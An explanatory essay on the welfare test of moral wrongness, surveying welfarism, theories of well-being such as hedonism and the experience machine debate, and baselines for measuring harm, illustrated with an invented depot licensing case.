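# Welfare as the Test of Moral Wrongness, and the Measurement of Harm

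## What the welfare test says and why it appeals

Welfare, or well-being, is how well or badly a life goes for the one who lives it. Every credible moral theory gives it some weight. Some philosophers go much further and hold that an act is wrong when, and because, it lowers the welfare of sentient beings, those that can have experiences that feel good or bad. This welfare test grew out of utilitarianism, the theory that people ought to bring about as much welfare as they can. People who have never read utilitarian philosophy often appeal to something like the test when they ask what harm an act does.

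The word "when" specifies which acts are wrong. Most philosophers drawn to the test also think that an act which lowers nobody's welfare is not wrong, since they think only welfare ultimately matters. The word "because" explains why wrong acts are wrong. On this view, poisoning a well is wrong because of what it does to the people and animals that drink from it, and it would be just as wrong if no law forbade it.

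That still leaves open whose welfare has to fall. On the *individual reading*, an act is wrong if it lowers anyone's welfare. On the *total reading*, an act is wrong if it lowers the sum of everyone's welfare, so gains to some people can make up for losses to others. Write Δuᵢ for the change that the act makes to the welfare of individual i:

- Individual reading: the act is wrong if and only if Δuᵢ < 0 for at least one i.
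- Total reading: the act is wrong if and only if Δu₁ + Δu₂ + … + Δuₙ < 0.

A sum cannot be negative unless at least one of its terms is. So if the same individuals exist whatever happens, every act that is wrong on the total reading is also wrong on the individual reading. The reverse is far from true, because nearly every law, road and job offer makes somebody worse off in some way.

### The depot case

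An invented licensing decision shows how much the two readings can differ. A council is deciding whether to license a depot that would run at night. Welfare is measured by life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, and a point-year is one point for one person for one year. Fifty workers, now at 3, would each rise by 0.4 for a year, a gain of 20 point-years. Three hundred neighbours, now at 7, would each fall by 0.1 for the year because of the noise, a loss of 30 point-years.

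If the council refused, the depot would open at another site, with the same gain to the workers, and 500 other neighbours would lose 0.1 each. The council could also grant a day-only licence, in which case the workers would gain 0.3 each and 50 neighbours would lose 0.1 each.

| Option | Workers | Neighbours | Total (point-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full licence | +20 | −30 (300 people) | −10 |
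| Refusal | +20 | −50 (500 people elsewhere) | −30 |
| Day-only licence | +15 | −5 (50 people) | +10 |

These figures are changes from today's situation, which is only one of the comparisons the council might use. On the total reading, the full licence is wrong and the day-only licence is permissible. On the individual reading, the day-only licence is also wrong, because it leaves fifty people slightly worse off. Refusal leaves 500 people worse off, so if the council is responsible for what happens at the other site, it has no permissible option. Anyone who wants to keep the individual reading has to narrow it, perhaps by ignoring small losses or holding the council responsible only for its own site.

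The total reading has a different problem, which is that a sum doesn't show that the neighbours get nothing from the workers' gain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of Utilitarianism* records the standard complaint that adding up happiness treats people as containers for it, and that an outcome in which one person undergoes horrific torture can count as good if enough others are happy.

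### Welfarism, consequentialism and utilitarianism

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on the value of outcomes. It doesn't specify which outcomes are good. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, someone who judged acts by the number of goats in Texas would still be a consequentialist. The Cambridge philosopher G.E. Moore held a more serious version, counting beauty and knowledge as good alongside pleasure.

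Bramble, in *Welfarism*, treats welfarism as a theory of what makes one possible world (a complete history of the universe) better than another. It holds that this depends entirely on how individuals fare. On Bramble's account, welfarism combined with consequentialism is utilitarianism. Standard utilitarianism also adds up individuals' welfare and demands that we produce as much of it as possible. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, puts the difference in symbols. Let W be how good things are overall and u₁ to uₙ the welfare of each individual. A welfarist holds that W is some function of the u's, W(u₁, …, uₙ). A utilitarian holds that this function is the plain sum, u₁ + … + uₙ. So every utilitarian is a welfarist, but a welfarist might prefer a function that favours the worst off.

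The usual utilitarian rule differs from the welfare test stated above because it requires the agent to maximise. As Norcross (2006) states the rule, an act is wrong if the agent could have done something else that produced more good, and right otherwise. Suppose the council had no day-only licence to offer. The full licence would then be right by the maximising rule, because −10 is better than −30, even though it lowers the total from today's level. An act that raises everyone's welfare can also be wrong by this rule, if some other act would have raised it more. The two rules agree only if "lowers" in the welfare test means "lowers below what the best available alternative would have given".

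Keller (2009), in *Welfarism*, treats welfarism as the view that morality as a whole is centrally concerned with the welfare of individuals, rather than as a theory of value alone, and argues that moral theories of several kinds can contain it. Ng shows one way to hold welfarism without full consequentialism. Suppose one person tries at great personal cost to save a dying stranger but, out of ignorance, uses a method that hastens the death, while another tries to kill for fun and by a fluke does some good. Most people think better of the would-be rescuer. Ng accounts for this by judging motives and consequences separately and applying welfarism only to consequences.

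The welfare test needs more than a theory of value, because it is a test of moral wrongness. A welfarist of Bramble's sort can agree that the full licence makes the world worse by 10 point-years and still ask whether the council would act wrongly in granting it. To conclude that it would, they need a further premise linking "worse" to "wrong", which welfarism about value does not supply.

Bramble also separates pure from impure welfarism. Pure welfarists think that only levels of welfare matter, so things can be better only if someone is in some way better off. Impure welfarists let other facts about welfare count, such as how evenly people share it or whether they deserve it. Bramble quotes a thought experiment from W.D. Ross in which two universes contain the same amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain, but in one the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable, and in the other the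 reverse. Ross thought very few people would hesitate to prefer the first. An impure welfarist can agree, but a pure welfarist has to explain the preference away or argue that wicked people cannot really flourish. In the depot case, an impure welfarist might care that the workers start at 3 and the neighbours at 7, while a pure welfarist looks only at the size of the gains and losses.

Welfarists also divide into narrow welfarists, who think one world can be better than another only if some of the same individuals exist in both, and wide welfarists, who think it is enough that whoever exists is better off. Nothing the council does changes who exists, so this disagreement doesn't affect the depot case.

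### From Bentham to the 1990s

Jeremy Bentham came close to the welfare test. In 1776 he called the greatest happiness of the greatest number the measure of right and wrong. His *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) then set out the principle of utility, under which one approves or disapproves of an action according to whether it appears to tend to increase or reduce the happiness of those it affects. This is nearly the same as the welfare test, with "happiness" in place of "welfare". Bentham later dropped the slogan about the greatest number because readers could take it to permit the misery of a few for the benefit of the many, however much the few lost.

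John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), kept happiness as the standard but ranked some pleasures above others in quality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also rejected the requirement to maximise happiness, which makes him an atypical utilitarian even though he is the theory's most widely read defender. Henry Sidgwick, the third of the classic utilitarians, used the distribution of happiness to choose between outcomes that were otherwise equally good.

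Later writers loosened the link with pleasure. In 1979, Amartya Sen divided utilitarianism into three parts: consequentialism; the adding up of utilities; and welfarism, the claim that the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on the utilities in it. This let critics, including Sen, attack welfarism by itself. Sumner's *Welfare, happiness, and ethics* (1996) defended welfare as the only basic ethical value but rejected the theories that equate it with pleasure or with getting what one wants. Andrew Moore and Roger Crisp's *Welfarism in moral theory* (1996) defined welfarism as the claim that individual well-being is the only consideration that fundamentally matters morally, and argued that the criticisms by Sen, G.E. Moore and others fail. Thirteen years later, Keller still found welfarism "neither consistently defined nor well understood".

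### A criterion of wrongness

The welfare test is a criterion of wrongness, not a definition of the word "wrong". It states when acts are wrong and what makes them wrong. Suppose one person thinks it wrong to break a promise to the dead even when nobody suffers, and another disagrees. They seem to be arguing about a single question. If "wrong" simply meant "lowers welfare", the first person would be contradicting themselves, like someone who describes a bachelor as married. But the first person understands the word, even if their view is mistaken.

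The test is an account of what makes acts wrong, not a procedure for making decisions. Critics of utilitarianism have long objected that nobody can work out all the consequences of every act for everyone. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that such objections confuse an account of what makes acts right with a method for choosing them. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick had all said something similar. Bentham did not expect anyone to run the calculation before every moral judgement, and Sidgwick saw no need for people to aim consciously at the goal that the criterion is based on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the criterion to the laws of physics, which govern a golf ball's flight even though players do not calculate forces before a shot. It also gives the example of investing, where total return is the criterion of a good stock, yet most people probably do better by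 buying an index fund than by trying to pick the stocks with the highest return.

*Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* observes that the simplest consequentialists use one principle both to judge which acts are wrong and to decide what to do. But consequentialists can use different principles for the two. A council with two hundred applications to decide might do best to apply a fixed noise limit without adding up point-years. The welfare test then applies to the choice of limit.

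Some critics think this leaves the criterion with no practical role, since people will ignore it whenever they make a real decision. The usual reply is that people can still use it to choose between procedures and to correct them. That seems right, but it has the uncomfortable implication that if most people calculate badly, the criterion might favour teaching them some other morality. Sidgwick took seriously the possibility that utilitarian reasoning should be confined to a small group who are good at it.

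### Why people find it attractive

Many people have the intuition that nothing would matter in a world without feeling beings. Welfarism explains this simply, since such a world contains no welfare and so nothing is at stake. Ng builds an argument from this intuition, starting from the premise that nothing is of moral consequence in a world that never contains any conscious being. Ng then claims the same for a world whose inhabitants can perceive but can never be happy or miserable, and concludes that in a world like ours, whatever is of moral consequence is so ultimately because of its effects on happiness and unhappiness.

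To support the claim about perceiving but unfeeling beings, Ng introduces Arthur, who insists that lying would still be wrong among them. In a different imagined world, lies do no damage and liven up conversation, as jokes do here, so everyone approves of them. Arthur's counterpart there says that lying would still be *good* if everyone lost the capacity to feel. If both worlds lost feeling and all memory of it, they could be exactly alike. Lying cannot be both bad and good in the same world, so Ng infers that it is neither. This is a decent reason to distrust Arthur's reaction, which may be left over from the world he knows. But someone could reply that either Arthur or his counterpart is right and the other is mistaken.

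The last step is shakier. Ng reasons that if something could matter here without affecting anyone's feelings, it could also matter in the unfeeling world, since there is no morally relevant difference between the two. But even if nothing can matter unless feeling beings exist, things other than their feelings might matter once they do. Similarly, football has no fouls without players, but a tackle isn't a foul because of how anybody feels about it. Someone who believes promises are binding can say that they bind only creatures capable of feeling, and that breaking one is wrong even when nobody suffers.

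Some people will also reject the argument's starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a world containing a single Vermeer painting and nobody to look at it. Anyone who thinks this world has some value doesn't share the intuition behind the argument.

A less ambitious case for welfarism starts from examples. Pleasure, health, prosperity and the end of a conflict all seem good chiefly because they make lives go better, while pain and injury seem bad chiefly because they make lives go worse. Bramble suggests the natural hypothesis that value is all about well-being. This is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how complete the list of examples is. Art may be an exception. The philosopher Susan Wolf argues that so many great works exist that losing any one of them would leave its audience no worse off overall, since they would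 have enjoyed another just as good, yet each work is valuable. Bramble answers that each great work benefits people in a way no other does, so without it they would be worse off in one respect, even if not on balance. This answer preserves the hypothesis but relies on a rather fine-grained notion of benefit.

The test probably appeals to people most because the alternatives are odd. Keller thinks that non-welfarists should hesitate when their view recommends making some people worse off for "a value that, in this case, is of no good to anyone". Bramble calls such views fetishistic and gives the example of blinding a sighted man, which would make him and a blind man more equal but does not seem good in any way. Another target is punishment that harms the guilty and helps nobody. Ng makes a similar point about knowledge by imagining two happy peoples, one rich and one poor, who live on planets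 light years apart and can never help each other. If they learned of each other's existence, the rich would grieve at being unable to help and the poor would feel their poverty. Learning the truth would be bad for everyone, and Ng thinks it would plainly be bad. Ng recognizes that a pluralist can reply that the knowledge is worth something but the misery outweighs it. So the example counts against putting knowledge above welfare, but only weakly against valuing knowledge at all.

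The charge of fetishism is also narrower than it first seems. It works against valuing equality for its own sake and against pure retribution, but not against a rule that forbids killing one person to save five, because that rule greatly benefits the person who would be killed. Bramble points out that impure welfarists are open to the charge as well, since they too allow that an outcome can be best without being best for anyone.

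These considerations all support the idea that welfare is what matters, but they do much less to show how to combine one person's welfare with another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on well-being notes that people who favour the worst off, or who defend a right not to suffer torture, can say that welfare is exactly what concerns them. This answers the argument, sometimes made by utilitarians, that any departure from maximising welfare must rest on some other value. A depot worker and a neighbour could agree with everything Keller and Ng say about the alternatives and still disagree about the licence.

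### What a good criterion has to do

A criterion of wrongness should give the right verdicts, or at least verdicts that people can accept after careful thought, and it should explain them. A complete list of wrong acts would give the right verdicts without explaining any of them. The two demands conflict. The welfare test explains a lot with a single idea, but each exception added to correct a bad verdict weakens the explanation.

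Finally, people have to be able to apply the test, though this does not require tracing every consequence. An observer has ample reason to think that a parent who tortures and kills a child makes things worse, even though the act might conceivably prevent some later catastrophe. Closer cases need numbers. The depot sums are easy only because the example supplies the figures. A real council would have to know what a worker's rise from 3 to 3.4 consists of before it could measure one.

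## Deciding what welfare is

A worker who moves from 3 to 3.4 reports slightly higher satisfaction with life. Whether the worker is better off, and by how much, depends on what welfare consists in. *Welfare* (Heathwood 2010) separates this question from the one that psychologists and self-help books usually answer. They might advise people to marry, exercise and stay in touch with friends, which may be good advice about what causes welfare. Philosophers ask what is good for a person in itself, apart from anything it leads to.

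Most theories of welfare are hedonist, desire or objective list theories. A complete theory lists what is good for people and explains what makes those things good. Roger Crisp's entry on well-being in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a hedonist and a desire theorist could agree that only pleasant experiences make a life better. The hedonist would say this is because the experiences are pleasant, while the desire theorist would say it is because people want them.

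### Hedonism

Hedonists believe that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, and that pleasure is good for people because it is pleasant. On this view, friendship and knowledge benefit people only by making their lives more pleasant or less painful. Hedonism is appealing partly because it's hard to see how anything could benefit someone who got no enjoyment from it. It also makes different goods comparable, at least in principle, by how much pleasure each brings.

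On Bentham's version, the value of a pleasure depends on its intensity and duration, so a faint pleasure can outweigh any other if it lasts long enough. Crisp asks readers to imagine a soul choosing between eighty years of very fulfilling human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster, which feels some faint pleasure for as long as the soul likes. If the human life contains 80,000 units of pleasure and the oyster gets one unit a year, then on this view the oyster has the better life once it lives for more than 80,000 years. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived.

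Mill's ranking of pleasures by quality avoids this result, since it makes reading Shakespeare worth more than any amount of basic animal pleasure. Critics reply that if the extra value doesn't come from intensity or duration, it doesn't come from pleasantness either, and Mill has stopped being a hedonist. Mill could say that the nobility of a pleasure makes it more pleasant, but then it is unclear why nobility isn't good in itself. A hedonist can instead accept that a long enough oyster life would be better. This keeps the theory simple, and people may be reluctant to accept it partly because they are bad at imagining an experience that lasts 80,000 years.

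Hedonism also has trouble explaining the welfare of people who care about things other than pleasure. Heathwood imagines someone with little interest in pleasure who wants to climb all the world's tallest peaks. How well her life goes seems to depend on whether she climbs them.

### Desire theories

Desire theorists think that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, and that getting it is good for them because they want it. A desire is satisfied when the thing desired happens, whether or not the person feels satisfied or even knows about it. Economists adopted this view because they can't observe pleasure and pain directly, but they can observe choices, which are evidence of what people want.

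Derek Parfit's example of an addictive drug is a problem for the simplest way of adding up satisfied desires. The drug gives no pleasure, but anyone who starts taking it wakes every morning with a very strong desire for it and suffers severely without it. The drug is free and will never run out. An addict would satisfy a strong desire every day for life, so the sum would rise, yet there seems to be no reason to start. The usual reply gives priority to desires about one's life as a whole, which for most people include the desire not to become an addict.

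But those desires can rest on ignorance. Crisp describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood and turns down work as a cook or a gardener because he has no conception of either life. Some desire theorists therefore appeal to what people would want if they knew all the facts. In the standard test of this version, the philosopher John Rawls imagines a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. The informed-desire theory implies that counting grass is the best life for her. Some philosophers accept this, if she really is informed and isn't neurotic. Information may also change people too much. Heathwood notes that a perfectly informed version of someone might prefer caviar and experimental music, which would be no use to the actual person, who hates both.

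Desire theorists also have to decide which desires bear on a person's own welfare. Most people would prefer that a stranger they will never hear of doesn't get migraines, but the stranger's good health hardly makes their own lives better. Counting only desires about one's own life excludes such preferences, but it also implies, oddly, that when the Red Sox won the World Series, fans who had longed for it were no better off.

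Crisp's main objection is that desire theorists have the explanation backwards. People want to write a great novel because they think it is worth doing, and their reason for thinking so is not that it would satisfy a desire. A desire theorist could answer that this explains where desires come from, and that a great novel would still add little to the welfare of an author who had no interest in having written it.

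### Objective list theories

Objective list theorists think that several things are good for people, whether or not those people want or enjoy them. The philosopher Brad Hooker tests whether something belongs on the list by asking whether a life with more of it is always better than an otherwise identical life with less. He concludes that innocent pleasure, significant achievement, important knowledge, autonomy and friendship pass. *The Objective Value of Appreciating Beauty and Living Morally*, a reply to Hooker, accepts his test and those five goods, but adds appreciating beauty and living morally, which Hooker had rejected.

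List theorists also disagree about why the items on their lists are good for people. Perfectionists say it is because they develop human nature. Some other theorists appeal to basic needs, while others think that each item makes life better in its own way, with no deeper explanation.

The most common objection to such lists is that they are elitist. Heathwood imagines a man who finds intellectual activity hollow and is much happier doing carpentry and playing softball. It is hard to believe that going through the motions of studying organic chemistry for its own sake would benefit him in any way, and nobody who wanted to reward him would offer him that.

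One reply is that an elitist theory can still be true. Crisp adds that a theory of welfare has no direct moral implications, so someone could hold a very elitist view of what is good for people and still oppose all paternalism. This second reply is less help to someone who uses the welfare test, which ties wrongness directly to welfare. If chemistry would benefit the carpenter, forcing him to study it is wrong only if the coercion does more harm, to him and others, than the chemistry does him good. If autonomy is on the list of goods, the coercion harms him more, but the benefit could still outweigh that harm.

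On a hybrid theory, the items on the list benefit people only when people also enjoy or want them. The carpenter then gains nothing from chemistry, and the mathematician gains nothing from counting grass except the pleasure, if pleasure is on the list.

### A betrayal the victim never discovers

The three theories agree about most ordinary losses. A broken leg hurts, stops people from doing what they want and keeps them from much that is worth doing. The theories disagree when a loss doesn't affect anyone's experience. Suppose Ben has a long affair and his wife Ana never finds out. Ben behaves no differently at home, and Ana's life feels exactly as it would have if he had been faithful.

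| Theory | Ana wants Ben to be faithful and never finds out | Ana doesn't mind either way and never finds out | Ana wants Ben to be faithful and finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | No loss | No loss | Loss: her distress |
| Desire theory | Loss: a strong desire goes unsatisfied | No loss | Loss: the same desire, plus her desire not to feel distress |
| Objective list with loving relationships on it | Loss: her marriage is worse than it seems | Probably a loss | Loss: the damage to the marriage, plus her distress |

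Hedonists find no loss in the first two cases because they accept the experience requirement, the claim that nothing can affect a person's welfare without affecting their experience. If it is true, two lives that feel exactly alike contain the same amount of welfare. People can accept the requirement without being hedonists. Some philosophers think experiences can be valuable for reasons other than pleasantness. Others think welfare depends on believing that one has what one wants. On that view, Ana's false belief does her as much good as a true one.

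The usual defence of the requirement is that what you don't know can't hurt you. Anyone who imagines Ana's situation may also be imagining how she would feel if she knew. Heathwood reports Thomas Nagel's reply that hedonists cannot explain why the discovery should upset her. Ana would be upset because she would think that something bad had already been happening to her. A hedonist could say that she would be mistaken and that people react this way for other reasons, but this explains away what she would be complaining about.

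If the requirement is correct, the affair lowers nobody's welfare, and it raises total welfare if Ben enjoys it. Someone who thinks that Ben wrongs Ana must then either reject the requirement or explain the wrong by something other than a loss of welfare.

### The experience machine

*The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) gives the best-known argument against the requirement. Nozick imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. You choose the experiences in advance, and once inside you think they are real. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay out. Nozick thought we would refuse because we want to do things as well as experience doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct.

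In Nozick's 1989 version of the experience machine, the choice to plug in is for life. Nozick also describes a case with no machine, in which an artist's friends and critics only pretend to admire the work, the artist's partner has secret affairs, and the children secretly detest their parent. Few people would want that life for their own children, however happy it felt. Nozick thinks contact with reality matters whether or not people want it, so his argument conflicts with desire theories as well as hedonism. Some people would gladly plug in, and a desire theorist has to say they would be better off inside.

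The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Reality matters to most people for its own sake, supposedly because it is good for them in itself. Experimenters have looked for other explanations. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) gave Nozick's original story to 79 first-year students, and 66 (84%) preferred reality. But about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that the story rules out, such as a worry that the machine might not work properly.

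In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along, and to decide whether to leave. Each version of the scenario described their life outside differently and went to 24 students. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% chose reality when told nothing about that life, 50% when told they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 13% when told they were really in a maximum-security prison. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. Status quo bias is psychologists' term for an irrational preference for leaving things as they are.

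The prison result is poor evidence for this, because anybody might prefer a pleasant illusion to prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the 13% without mentioning the prison. The Monaco result is better evidence, since half the group turned down a real life that sounds very enjoyable. But as Basil Smith objected in 2011, leaving the machine still means losing every relationship one seems to have, so attachment to particular people may explain some of the answers.

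Weijers tried to design a choice in which neither option was the status quo. Students advised a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine half far more. Of 77 students, about 45% thought Boris should choose reality, roughly 40 percentage points fewer than with Nozick's story. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes 16 points of the difference to removing irrelevant factors, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to neutralising the status quo. On those figures, the status quo by itself explains less than a third of the change. If choosing for a stranger also weakens people's attachment to their present lives, the status quo's share rises to about 60%.

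Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that Boris's life in the machine was much more enjoyable than his real one, so someone could value reality and still think the extra pleasure outweighed it. Rowland gave 81 online participants a version in which both lives would be equally happy, and 73 of them (90%) chose reality. Participants could not answer that the lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a serious mistake. It probably mattered little, because Rowland also asked for explanations, and only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference.

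A more serious difficulty is that choosing reality requires no sacrifice in Rowland's version. Someone almost certain of hedonism would still choose it, in case hedonism is false. This is the problem named in the title of Weijers and Nicholls (2018), *Freebie Problem*. They discuss a related argument by Eden Lin, who compares two lives that feel identical, one real and one in a machine, without asking whether anyone would plug in. Lin takes the real life to contain more welfare, and Weijers and Nicholls ask how anyone knows that.

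Relationships seem to account for much of what people value in reality. In the 2018 experiments, 58% of 140 online participants refused a permanent place in a machine. When the story added that all their family and friends had already entered separate machines, only 32% of 101 participants refused. This helps hedonists less than it may appear to, because the machine offered enhanced versions of the same people in both stories, so anyone who stayed out to be with the real ones cared about more than how their company felt. Similarly, Hindriks and Douven found that 71% of people refused a machine, but only 47% refused a pill that would make them happier without cutting them off from the world around them.

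Philosophers don't seem to be much better judges. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had misimagined the story in some way, compared with 39% of laypeople. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still cites status quo bias and adds risk aversion. Both probably inflate the number of refusals. But Rowland's explanation fits more of the results: many people think contact with reality is good for them and that enough pleasure can be worth more. De Brigard's own figures also support this explanation, since far more students would leave the machine for Monaco than for prison.

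### Pleasure in other people's suffering

Hedonists count all pleasure as good for the person who feels it, including pleasure in someone else's misfortune. On the total reading of the welfare test, this can make cruelty permissible. Suppose a crowd humiliates a man, who loses 3 point-years, and forty onlookers enjoy it enough to gain 0.1 each. They gain 4 point-years together, so the total rises by 1. On the individual reading, the act is wrong because the man is worse off, but the day-only licence is wrong for the same reason.

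Bramble records two replies that pure welfarists can give. Irwin Goldstein accepts that malicious pleasure is good for the person who feels it, and suggests that people think otherwise because they confuse the pleasure's value with the character of the person enjoying it. Heathwood mentions a similar thought, that such pleasures may be so offensive precisely because someone is getting a good they don't deserve. These replies may be right about the onlookers' welfare, but they leave the total at +1. Anyone who uses the test and agrees with Goldstein has to accept the verdict or change how the test adds up gains and losses.

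Fred Feldman suggests that the value of a pleasure for someone depends partly on what they take pleasure in, so pleasure in something ugly or false might be worth less. If malicious pleasure counted for half, the onlookers' gain would shrink to 2 and the total would be −1, but with more than sixty onlookers the total would be positive again. Only a weight of zero or less keeps the total negative for a crowd of any size. And if malicious pleasure counts for less because enjoying cruelty is morally wrong, the test relies on a moral judgement that it was supposed to explain.

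Other theories of welfare don't automatically do better. A desire theorist faces the same problem with the onlookers' desire to see the man suffer. Hooker's list includes only *innocent* pleasure, which gives the right verdict but raises the same question about circularity.

### Doubts about the concept of welfare

All these theories assume that being good *for* someone is a distinct kind of value. G.E. Moore denied this in 1903. He thought that if Ana says pleasure is good for her, she can mean only that her pleasure is good or that it is good that she has it. On his view, "for her" specifies whose pleasure it is and adds nothing to the meaning of "good".

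In *Against 'Good For'/'Well-Being', for 'Simply Good'*, Hurka (2021) revives the challenge by arguing that no philosophically useful concept of "good for" remains once one sets aside merely descriptive uses and those that reduce to "simply good". Hurka distinguishes two meanings of the common claim that welfare is relative to a subject. It could mean that the facts that make something good for Ana must involve her in some way, or that the value itself is relative to her. Lin published a response in 2025.

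Crisp replies that Moore assumes what he needs to prove, namely that "good" is enough for every evaluation we want to make. If we say only "It is good that Ana is happy", we assess the world from no one's point of view, as we might assess a world that contains only a Vermeer, and we leave out that her happiness is good for her. Crisp also mentions the opposite strategy of doing without "good" where possible and speaking only of what is good for individuals and what people have reason to do.

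Moore's challenge matters more to the individual reading of the welfare test than to the total reading. Someone who applies the total reading could accept the challenge and add up the good things in people's lives without calling them good for anyone. The individual reading needs the idea that an act can be worse for a particular person, because without it there is nothing special about a loss that is outweighed by a gain elsewhere.

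T.M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), raises a more practical doubt. Scanlon agrees that success in one's rational aims and personal relations makes a life better. But a theory of welfare would have to explain what unites such things and how to compare them, and Scanlon thinks this depends too much on context for any theory to succeed. People also don't seem to need such a theory. Someone who listens to Alison Krauss because they enjoy her music doesn't need to add that enjoyment increases their welfare. Scanlon also denies that welfare is a single total in which a gain makes up for a loss, since giving up comfort now for the sake of health later still feels like a sacrifice.

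Crisp answers that these goods are all parts of welfare, as opposed to moral or aesthetic value. The remark about enjoyment sounds odd only because everyone already knows that enjoyment makes life better, but it would be worth making to an ascetic. To Crisp, giving blood feels like a minor sacrifice, while going to the dentist feels like weighing present pain against future pain. People also weigh quite different goods against each other when they consider a well-paid job far from their friends and family. Someone who can't help everyone has to compare the benefits they could provide, which is hard without some general idea of welfare.

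These answers show that people can compare the parts of a life, but the total reading also requires precise amounts. A person can reasonably decide that a job isn't worth the move without being able to say that it would leave them 0.4 points worse off. Heathwood notes that a list theorist would seem to need a single scale on which, for instance, the knowledge from a newspaper article might equal the freedom that drivers gain each day from a higher speed limit. Some philosophers doubt that there are any facts about such equivalences. Hedonists have less of a problem, since they compare only pleasures and pains.

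### What the council has to settle first

The depot figures come from a life-satisfaction scale, so the council has to decide what a score is evidence of. A hedonist would treat it as a rough sign of how pleasant someone's life is, and a desire theorist as a sign of whether they are getting what they want. A list theorist would also want to know about their friendships and achievements. Sumner comes closest to treating satisfaction with one's life as welfare itself.

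The council must also decide whether to accept the experience requirement, and its choice can change the verdict. Suppose another 150 neighbours want no lorries on their street but never see or hear the ones that come. Their scores stay the same. On hedonism they lose nothing, so the day-only licence still raises the total by 10 point-years. On a desire theory they lose something they want. If each loss were as bad as a fall of 0.1 points for a year, together they would lose 15 point-years, and the licence would lower the total by 5. To reach that figure, the council would have to count a desire about one's street as a desire about one's own life and choose a rate for converting frustrated desires into points.

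Nozick thinks most people would prefer a life of increasing happiness to one of decreasing happiness, even if the decreasing one contained slightly more happiness in total. A council that simply adds up point-years assumes that the order makes no difference. If some residents would enjoy their neighbours' discomfort, the council also needs to decide how much weight to give that pleasure. It should settle these questions before it collects any scores, because otherwise it could choose whichever theory supports the licence it already wants to grant.

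## Choosing the comparison that makes something a harm

A council that has settled what its scores measure still has to decide what to compare them with. Under the welfare test, an act is wrong if it lowers welfare, so the test needs another level of welfare for comparison. Philosophers call the situation used for this comparison the baseline. It could be how things stood before the act, what would have happened without the act, what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, or the best result the agent could have brought about. Some philosophers use no baseline and count an act as harmful if it causes someone to be in a bad state.

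In the depot case, three of these baselines give three different totals for the full licence. (Assume that the 50 neighbours who would lose out under the day-only licence are among the 300 who would lose out under the full one.)

| Full licence compared with | Workers | 300 neighbours | 500 people near the other site | Total (point-years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today (before the act) | +20 | −30 | 0 | −10 |
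| Refusal (what would otherwise happen) | 0 | −30 | +50 | +20 |
| Day-only licence (best alternative) | +5 | −25 | 0 | −20 |

On the total reading, the full licence is wrong if the council compares it with today or with the day-only licence, and permissible if the council compares it with refusal. Changing the baseline adds the same number to every option's total. This can change which totals fall below zero, but the day-only licence always ranks first, the full licence second and refusal last. If the baseline is today, only the day-only licence passes. If it is refusal, all three options pass, including refusal itself, which scores zero. If it is the best alternative, only the best option can pass, as under the maximising rule.

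Compared with refusal, the licence raises total welfare by 20 point-years but leaves each of the 300 neighbours at 6.9 instead of 7. It therefore harms all of them, and on the individual reading that makes it wrong, however much the 500 people near the other site gain.

The result of "doing nothing" depends on local rules. If an ignored application lapses, the depot opens at the other site and the figures are the same as for refusal. If the law grants ignored applications, doing nothing produces the full licence, so formally granting it harms nobody by that comparison. If harm is judged without any comparison, the neighbours' losses may not count either, because someone at 6.9 out of 10 isn't badly off. The workers may well be badly off at 3.4, but the licence didn't cause that.

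### The counterfactual account

The most popular account of harm uses what would otherwise have happened as its baseline. Carlson (2018) gives the standard version in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*: something harms a person overall if and only if that person would have been better off, on balance, without it. Let u(A) be someone's lifetime welfare if A happens, and u(not-A) their lifetime welfare in the most similar possible world where A doesn't happen. A harms them if u(not-A) is greater than u(A), and the difference is the size of the harm. If u(A) is greater, A benefits them.

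Someone who breaks your leg while saving your life harms you in one respect but benefits you overall. The account explains how a painless death can harm a person, since they would otherwise have had more good life. It also seems to leave open what welfare is, so that hedonists and desire theorists can both use it, although De Villiers-Botha (2018) argues in *Harm* that this neutrality is illusory.

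Norcross's example of a doctor shows why most philosophers prefer this baseline to the situation before the act. A terminally ill patient's pain is getting worse. The best treatment also causes suffering, but less than the illness would have caused. The patient is worse off after the treatment than before it, so a before-and-after comparison implies that the doctor has harmed them. The counterfactual account implies that the doctor has benefited them, which is clearly right, because they would have suffered more without the treatment.

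A before-and-after comparison can also miss harms. Johansson and Risberg's *A Simple Analysis of Harm* describes a boy who is recovering from a long illness when his mother gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms permanent. He ends up no worse off than he was before she acted, but she has obviously harmed him.

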